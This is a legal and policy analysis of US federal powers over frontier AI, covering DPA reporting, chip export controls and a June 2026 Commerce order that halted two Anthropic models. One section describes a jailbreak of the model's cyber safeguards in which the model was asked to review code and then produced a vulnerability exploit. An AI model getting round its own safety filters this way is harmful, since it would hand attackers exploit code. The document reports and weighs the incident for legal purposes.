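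The Institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act and thinks it unlikely. Administrations have rarely used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used the priorities power to speed up production of masks and ventilators, and the allocation power to keep scarce protective equipment in the country. Both uses aimed to get more supplies to Americans, which is nearly the opposite of stopping a product. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market under Title I, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence. Advanced chips might qualify in a shortage, but a model is much harder to call scarce because its developer can serve copies to millions of people.

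### The proposed rule for cloud providers

Commerce also tried to learn about foreign developers through the American companies that rent computers to them. A developer abroad does not need to own advanced chips if it can use them over the internet, and the data centre's owner may know little about the customer beyond its payment details.

On 19 January 2021, Trump ordered Commerce to propose rules for checking the identity of foreign cloud customers. Biden's 2023 order added reporting on AI training, and in January 2024 BIS proposed rules covering both. The proposal would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those who came through foreign resellers. Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer's purchase could allow it to train a large model that might be useful for malicious cyber activity.

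This proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. It would therefore have avoided the argument over the DPA, but the government would have learned nothing from it about an American developer training a model for itself.

The cloud rule was also unfinished when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation removed Biden's instruction about AI training but left Trump's 2021 order on identity checks in place.

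### The position in December 2026

The DPA has always been a temporary law. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, usually before they expired. Most of the Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026. The annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

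The latest extension was part of a temporary government funding bill, H.R. 6500. The bill's text in the Congressional Record moves the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026, and the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) records that Trump signed it on 2 September. The Act is therefore still in force in early December but expires within days. Government funding expires on the same date, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass either a large year-end package or another short extension.

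The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would renew the law for longer, until 30 September 2031, and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information to $100,000. It would also limit the priorities power to declared emergencies and disasters, making Title I even less useful against an AI developer. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

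It is not entirely clear what happens to section 705 if the Act lapses. The section's first sentence lets the president collect information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A government lawyer could read this as permission to keep sending surveys until December 2028. But Congress exempted a few sections from the expiry date, and *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) does not list section 705 among them. A company's lawyer would argue that the two-year clause expires with the section that contains it. Either way, prosecutors could still pursue a company for an offence it committed before the lapse.

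No current executive order has revived the reporting duty. Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary reviews and explicitly rules out licensing or clearance before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A December 2025 order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, went slightly further by telling the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. That instruction did not itself require anything of developers. Some already have to report to state governments under laws such as California's.

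## How far do export controls reach into AI?

Export controls affect AI mainly through chips. As of early December 2026, BIS decides which foreign companies may buy the most advanced American AI chips. Since 19 November it has also required licences for many overseas data centres that rent such chips to Chinese companies. These rules limit who can train a large model abroad, but they set no safety conditions for a developer training one in the United States. BIS has no licence requirement specific to model weights, and it generally cannot control weights that a developer has already published.

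Unlike the DPA, ECRA has no expiry date, so BIS will keep these powers whatever Congress does on 11 December.

### When an export needs a licence

ECRA authorises the president to control exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS exercises most of this authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to "items", meaning physical products, software and technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a chip design.

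With some exceptions, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover all items in the United States and all American-made items abroad. They also cover some foreign-made products that depend on American technology or manufacturing equipment. This matters for AI because most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. For example, an American company can ship an ordinary office printer to France without asking BIS. A licence requirement usually comes from the control list, an end-use rule, the Entity List or an is-informed letter.

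The control list describes items by their technical properties. It has more than 3,000 entries, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and the reason for each control helps determine which destinations need a licence. For AI chips, BIS relies heavily on a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A TPP of 4,800 is enough to bring a data-centre chip under the main entry.

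End-use rules depend on what the buyer plans to do. An item that is not on the control list still needs a licence if the exporter knows that someone will use it to develop or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles. Other rules cover military uses in certain countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, and that an exporter cannot escape the rule by deliberately avoiding the facts. If an American company learned that a foreign customer wanted its biology model for a weapons programme, it would need a licence to send the weights, even though the list does not mention them.

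The Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that need special scrutiny. Once BIS lists a company, suppliers generally need a licence to send it items subject to the EAR, including ordinary ones. For example, BIS listed the Chinese AI chip designer Cambricon in December 2022, citing the company's attempts to acquire American items for China's military modernisation.

A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended this rule in November after trade negotiations with China. The suspension was due to run until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Unless BIS has prolonged it, the rule applies again.

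BIS can use an is-informed letter to require one company to get a licence for a stated export that could involve a prohibited use or user. The requirement takes effect at once, without public rulemaking, and BIS can also give the notice orally. On 26 August 2022, BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring licences for certain chips going to China and Russia because of the risk of military use. Six weeks later, it issued a public rule covering the whole industry.

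These letters let BIS respond to a danger before it has worked out a general rule. They are also hard for the recipient's competitors to plan around, because they may not know what BIS has told the recipient. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says BIS is using them more often and warns that they make the requirements more volatile. A letter still needs a legal basis in ECRA or the EAR, which became an issue when Commerce sent one to Anthropic in June 2026.

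BIS can also restrict some of what Americans do when no controlled item is involved. The EAR forbid "US persons" (American companies, citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States) from supporting certain weapons programmes without a licence. CSET gives the example of an American using an AI model to help develop a biological weapon, which would be illegal even if the model were foreign or freely available. In December 2022 Congress allowed BIS to extend these controls to cover support for any foreign military, security or intelligence service.

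When a company applies for a licence, BIS normally consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Under the regulations, officials may have to presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case. BIS can also attach conditions to a licence, so it can sometimes permit a sale while limiting how the buyer uses the product.

### Penalties and investigations

Wilfully breaking the export rules is a crime. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* sets a maximum fine of $1 million for each violation and, for individuals, a maximum prison term of 20 years. A court must also order anyone convicted of violating an export control to forfeit property connected with the offence.

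BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that anyone acted wilfully, but it must offer a hearing first. The statutory maximum is $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The government adjusts the fixed amount for inflation, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty Amounts Increased for Import, Export, FTZ, Other Violations* gives the current figure as $374,474. That figure took effect on 15 January 2025 under the Department of Commerce's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* (2024).

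The figure did not rise in 2026. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget office (OMB) called off the annual increase because a government shutdown had prevented officials from publishing the October 2025 price data used to calculate it. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* confirms that the freeze covers export controls.

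For AI chips, the maximum fine depends much more on the value of the transaction than on the fixed amount. If a distributor illegally ships $40 million of chips, BIS can fine it up to twice that amount, or $80 million. BIS can also revoke the distributor's licences and forbid it from exporting any controlled items. A chipmaker that sells worldwide would probably fear that ban more than the fine.

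ECRA lets investigators subpoena witnesses, seize controlled goods, make arrests, carry firearms and set up companies for undercover work. They may also "require, inspect, and obtain" records from anyone subject to the statute. BIS can therefore demand to know where an American developer has sent its weights. But Congress gave BIS this power to enforce export controls, so it is an awkward basis for demanding the safety tests of a model that has never left the country.

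### What a chip licence controls

BIS introduced its main controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, with the stated aim of limiting China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips and develop AI. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 to stay within the limits, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. BIS restricted those too in October 2023. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

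By the autumn of 2026, exporting the most advanced chips to about 40 countries required a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Exports to any other country also required one if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

Suppose an American developer wants 50,000 advanced chips to train a model using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, as in the earlier example. It doesn't need an export licence to install them in Texas or start training there. If it puts them in Malaysia instead, BIS's newest rule applies, but that rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States as long as the supplier reports to BIS every month. The supplier has to identify the chips, their quantity, destination and users, but doesn't have to tell BIS what the model can do or how the developer has tested it.

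A Chinese company that wants the same 50,000 chips as an American developer needs a licence from BIS. BIS can refuse because the chips might help China's armed forces, and without the chips the company may have to train a smaller model or wait much longer. Licensing therefore affects which countries' developers have enough computing power. The American developer can still train a dangerous model without breaking any chip rule.

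The Institute for Law & AI thinks export controls could in theory support licensing requirements for creating AI as well as distributing it. BIS could try to use a licence for an overseas data centre to impose safety conditions on an American company's models. But the company could avoid the conditions by keeping its chips at home, and BIS would still have to connect the conditions to national security or foreign policy.

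### The H200 policy for China

A licence requirement restricts trade only as much as officials want it to. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia still needed a licence, but the government was now willing to grant one.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records released on 19 November 2026 by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The records showed that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which is separate from BIS's Entity List.

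If Tencent had received 150,000 H200s and each had completed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, it could have finished the training run in the example in a little over three weeks:

(1.2 × 10²⁶) ÷ (150,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

That is only an illustration, because the approvals included AMD chips and the companies might have used their chips mainly to serve customers. Nvidia and AMD had not shipped any of these chips by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China. The records are better evidence of what the administration was prepared to allow than of what Chinese developers obtained.

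Export controls show how much discretion BIS has. Under the same statute, one administration can try to keep advanced chips out of China and the next can approve the sale of hundreds of thousands of them there. Congress can investigate, as Mast's committee has done, or change the law.

### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. Some of the chips may have gone on to China illegally, but others stayed in local data centres that rented them to Chinese companies.

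Renting out computing capacity appeared to be lawful. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing it was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sent the customer no product, software or technology. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its approach in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that applies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. BIS announced the rule on 15 November, the Federal Register put it on display the next day, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

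Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS decides on applications case by case.

The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 750, which it attributes to the news site TechCrunch. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would need almost 13 years to complete the example training run, so BIS has set the threshold far below what a company would need to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. A threshold this low also covers companies that only want to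 run models or train small ones.

BIS adds together the chips a Chinese company rents in data centres that operate as one system, so the company cannot avoid the rule by renting 500 in each of two such centres. Data centres and chip suppliers are also supposed to check who owns their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

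The rule can also cover chips that a data centre already has. If a centre in Singapore starts by serving local banks and later rents most of its chips to a Chinese AI company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Singapore that needs a licence. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". The rule makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

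BIS added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved companies.

BIS may have trouble defending the data-centre rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether ECRA lets BIS regulate the service of providing computing power as well as the export of chips. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. A company challenging the rule would cite that support as evidence that BIS did not already have the power.

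BIS's best answer is that the rule regulates chips, which remain subject to the EAR after they leave the United States. That argument is strong when a supplier ships new chips knowing that a Chinese company will use them, but weaker when the chips stay in the same building with the same owner and only the customer changes.

BIS has also claimed that some of this renting was already illegal. It says a 2023 rule applies when a Chinese company buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies that broke the rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about these earlier arrangements "contestable". A data centre operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could reasonably complain that BIS had changed the rules retroactively.

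The November rule covers chips exported to other countries, so it does not appear to restrict a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia. Commerce's unfinished proposal on foreign cloud customers would at least have required American providers to report some of these rentals.

### The brief control on model weights

BIS adopted its only control written for model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule mostly concerned chips. It would have required licences for them worldwide, with exceptions for close allies, and capped how much computing power many other countries could buy.

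The part on weights covered the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers had not published the weights. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence requirement for exporting these weights to any user in any country, subject to exceptions. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, the same as in Biden's reporting order. The developer in the earlier example could still have trained its model, kept the weights in Texas and sold access to American customers without a licence, but it might have needed one to copy the weights to a data centre abroad.

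The control was aimed more at theft and foreign military use than at safety in general. Because the licence requirement depended on the amount of computing used in training, it could have covered a harmless model and would have missed a dangerous one trained with less.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but the Trump administration abandoned it that month. Accounts differ on when the rule ended, partly because many headlines at the time announced that BIS had rescinded it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* is one example, but it reports that BIS had only announced a plan to rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it in the meantime. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

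BIS formally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, as part of the new rule on data centres. Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight confirm that the repeal removed the control on weights. BIS kept a few provisions about chips, including a licence exception for manufacturing them and worldwide coverage of certain foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

No entry on the control list now covers frontier model weights as such. Unpublished weights probably still count as technology or software under the EAR, so exporting them can still require a licence on other grounds. An American developer would generally need a licence to send its weights to a company on the Entity List, and BIS could require one for another customer by sending the developer an is-informed letter. Whether BIS can control API access is disputed.

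### Why published weights are different

The EAR generally do not apply to published software and technology. According to the Institute for Law & AI, "published" means available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. If a developer puts its weights on a public website for anyone to download and share, a laboratory in Beijing can use them without a licence. The Diffusion Rule did not change this for even the most powerful models, because it covered only closed weights.

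A developer's own terms could make it harder to tell whether model weights count as published under export controls. If the developer lets only approved researchers download the weights and forbids them to share the file, the weights are probably still unpublished. Their status is less clear if anyone can download them but the developer restricts some ways of redistributing them.

The exclusion exists partly because licensing cannot stop a particular foreign company from getting a file that thousands of people have already copied. It also protects scientific publication and free speech. In the 1990s, courts found that export rules restricting the publication of encryption software violated the First Amendment because they required people to get the government's permission before speaking.

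It isn't clear that model weights deserve the same protection as source code. People can read source code and learn from it, while weights are billions of numbers that mainly make a computer do something. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that this difference could make restrictions on weights easier to defend. BIS would still have to change its regulations before it could treat published weights like a controlled chip, and the developer of those weights would probably sue.

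BIS keeps some power over what Americans do with published models. CSET notes that the restrictions on supporting weapons programmes cover a person's conduct, so they apply even when the software is open source. An American engineer who adapts a published model for a foreign missile programme can go to prison. BIS cannot use these restrictions to recall the model or to stop foreigners abroad from downloading it.

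### How well BIS enforces the rules

BIS can be effective against an established company with records to inspect and a business to lose. In April 2023, the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty over sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Smugglers are harder to punish because they may use false documents, sell through several intermediaries and close their companies when officials start to investigate.

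BIS is also small for the amount of trade it oversees. Congress gave it $191 million in fiscal year 2024 for licensing and enforcement across every industry it covers. As of 2025, a single BIS export control officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia, although Southeast Asia had become the main concern for chip diversion. With the host country's cooperation, an officer can visit a data centre and count the chips, but cannot tell by looking at them who is using them over the internet.

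BIS therefore relies heavily on companies to check their customers. The November rule also makes chip suppliers ask about their customers' customers. Large suppliers can probably do this, but they lose money whenever they find a reason not to sell.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, suggests that enforcement has problems beyond a lack of staff. Megaspeed has faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, report that Commerce agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025.

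A Commerce spokesman said the Department had followed proper procedure. BIS can investigate crimes but cannot prosecute them, so sending a case to the Justice Department is not suspicious in itself. The order of events also does not prove that Nvidia's lawyers caused the transfer.

The delay that followed is harder to explain. BIS does not need a criminal conviction to put a company on the Entity List, and it can issue a temporary order to prevent an imminent violation. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the list on 23 November 2026, about a year after the case moved to the Justice Department and less than a month after The New York Times drew attention to the company. Investigators sometimes delay action to avoid alerting a suspect, but Commerce's public defence, as reported, did not mention this. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings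 associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its own rule on data centres as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads that unusual wording as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. BIS now has to decide which data centres get licences under the rule and which violations to punish.

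## Was the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models lawful, and what did it show?

The order probably exceeded Commerce's authority when it stopped ordinary customers from using two Anthropic models, although no court ruled on it. The order relied on export law, and BIS had told companies for years that a foreigner who uses software on an American server has not received an export of it. Commerce had a better case for controlling the models' weights, but customers never receive those. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, and the customer that had sued then dropped its case.

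### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. The company sold Fable 5 to the public with filters that block dangerous requests about hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

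At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Lutnick. Its main demand was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a report in Business Standard by Bloomberg, which saw a copy. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

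According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a foreign person is anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a bank in London, a Canadian student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own researchers. It did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

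Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June, though Fable 5 stayed offline. His second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, which cited a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

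### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

Much of the government's public account comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. In that account, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports it, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export control as a last resort. Axios reports a similar complaint from the administration, that Anthropic failed to respond seriously, but doesn't name an official.

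Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

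Its later post added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic then gave other models the same work. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration.

That comparison is the most specific evidence from either side, and it makes the "cyber weapon" description look exaggerated. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained. A more skilled attacker might have obtained more with the same technique. Anthropic did not address, in either of its posts, the claim that it refused to act when officials first asked.

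The role of Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had raised concerns with the White House before the order. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, declined to confirm or deny this, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler said it was the job of another part of Commerce and named the Center. If he meant that the Center had assessed Fable 5 for this purpose, then the Center helped BIS stop a release that it had no power to stop itself. But Anthropic says the Center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency ban, unless the researchers reached this view after 12 June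 or other officials disagreed with them.

Some people suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* notes speculation that the government was singling the company out.

Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's designation. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California found in August that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security reasons in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither case concerned the export order, so they provide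 little evidence of why Lutnick signed it.

### The statute and regulation behind the letter

Lutnick's letter cited a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), and a BIS regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b).

Under the ECRA section in the U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the president sets up a process in which several departments identify such technologies that are essential to national security. The public must have a chance to comment. Commerce then controls the technologies "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", according to the text on FindLaw. It may use interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence.

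Commerce had to identify the technology first. The models had been on the market for three days, and Commerce has not pointed to any public process that identified them or frontier models in general. It could cite a 2018 notice in which BIS listed AI among possible emerging technologies, but BIS was asking for advice on which technologies to identify. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the required process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

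Congress provided for interim controls on technology that the government has already identified, so they seem to fill the gap between identifying a technology and writing detailed regulations for it. That wording weighs against imposing an interim control before collecting comments, although Commerce could make a reasonable policy argument that waiting for comments would make the control useless in an emergency. BIS's general exemption from notice-and-comment rulemaking does not remove the comment requirement, because the requirement is in ECRA itself.

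The regulation suits an urgent letter better. It lets BIS inform a company that "specific exports" need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries. It covers any item subject to the EAR, and BIS does not have to identify an emerging technology first.

### Is a running model "technology"?

Export law defines technology as the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A running AI model does not fit that definition neatly, because it combines weights and software on a server and the customer receives only its answers.

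Commerce did not need to settle this for every part of the order. The regulation covers software as well as technology, so BIS could use it to stop Anthropic from copying the weights to a dangerous customer's server abroad. But the ECRA section covers only technology, and the deemed-export rule, which Commerce needed to reach foreigners inside the United States, covers only technology and source code.

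Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on the dangerous content it can produce, and on any use of it. He thinks the weights fit export law best, because they are the actual technology. A foreign researcher at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives technology. But a control on weights alone would have left customers free to use Fable 5, and might have locked out some of the researchers who could fix it.

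The letter requires a licence for the models themselves. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, says this would be the first time Commerce has treated an AI model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also does not name any item that the models are necessary to develop, produce or use.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing, could not provide a legal basis for the order because it covered transfers of model weights rather than ordinary use of a model.

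### Does answering a prompt release the model?

Suppose two Canadian engineers, one in Toronto and one in Chicago, each ask Fable 5 to find a bug in a program. The model's answer goes to Toronto, but its weights stay on the server. Nothing has to leave the United States to answer the engineer in Chicago, so Commerce can call that exchange a deemed export only if Anthropic has "released" technology or source code to the engineer.

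The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that it has not. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The engineer in Chicago never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, but BIS does not treat that possibility as a release. An American company can therefore give the engineer in Chicago a whole compiled program without making a deemed export. Answering his question with a program he cannot copy is probably not a deemed export either.

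Harvard Law Review also raises the possibility that Fable 5 was exempt because so many people were using it. That argument seems weaker because the exemption is for software that people can obtain and pass on, and Anthropic's customers could do neither with Fable 5.

### BIS's cloud opinions

BIS has answered similar questions about cloud computing in three advisory opinions. In the first, BIS (2009) concluded that rented computing power was outside the EAR and that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. But Anthropic could comply with Commerce's June 2026 order only by knowing every user's nationality or blocking all users.

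The second opinion, which BIS's online list *Advisory Opinions* dates to 11 January 2011, dealt with foreign staff. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013), BIS decided that a cloud provider does not need deemed-export licences for foreign administrators who maintain its systems. The opinion would help Anthropic defend employing a foreign engineer who keeps its servers running, but it would help much less with a foreign researcher who opens the file of weights.

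The third is closest to Fable 5. In that case, customers used all of an application's features on the provider's server instead of downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found "no export of software" in this arrangement, even when the customer was a foreign government. But it said "there may be export of technology in this context", without explaining when. If an engineer abroad used an online program to design a missile part, the finished design might count as technology even though the program stayed in the United States.

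The opinions do not fully settle the question. BIS tied its 2009 answer to the facts in the request, where customers ran their own programs and the provider could not see them. Anthropic supplies the model that writes the answers, and it keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A government lawyer could fairly argue that Anthropic has more control over what it sends abroad than a company that only rents out computers.

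BIS can also change its position, but the opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown says companies across the industry had relied on them. A court would expect an ordinary regulator to explain such a change. Even in its November rule on rented chips, BIS did not declare remote access to be an export.

### From military intelligence to a worldwide ban

The regulation that Lutnick cited is quite narrow. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus countries under the strictest American embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. It covers the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of these countries' armed services, such as Russia's GRU, wherever those organisations are located. It also covers work on certain military items that supports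 such an organisation.

Commerce had some reason to worry about these users. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence.

The argument for a worldwide ban is that a GRU officer would open an account under a false identity. He might pose as a Dutch security consultant and pay with a Dutch bank card. Since Anthropic could not identify him, Commerce could say that every foreign account carried some risk of diversion.

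But that reasoning removes the limits from the regulation, because almost any product sold online could reach a spy with a false name. The regulation refers to "specific exports", while Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person. The officer could also pose as an American, and the order left Americans free to use the models. Commerce would have had a much stronger case if it had required licences only for customers in the named countries, or for accounts with signs of a link to military intelligence.

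The regulation also requires BIS to presume that it will refuse a licence. That presumption makes sense for the GRU but is odd for a Swedish hospital.

### The best case for Commerce

Commerce could argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, without having to prove that using the model is always an export. Rozenshtein notes that the EAR already cover some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, and that an answer could be controlled if it contains information necessary to develop or use such equipment or software. The release would then be easy to show, because Anthropic sends the answer directly to the user. The 2014 opinion does not rule out this argument.

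Most answers contain no cyberattack technology. If Fable 5 helps a French baker rewrite her menu, Anthropic has not exported any. Lutnick's letter required licences for the models and did not identify any dangerous category of answer. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that future answers do not exist yet, so a ban on access comes close to restricting the "potential access" that BIS has said is not a release.

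Commerce would therefore have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreigners, and that nothing short of a complete ban was enough. This is its strongest argument, and it depends on how serious the jailbreak was. If Fable 5 had been giving users working attacks on power grids, a judge might well have tolerated a broad temporary order. According to Anthropic, other models still on sale could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 could, so banning it prevented very little.

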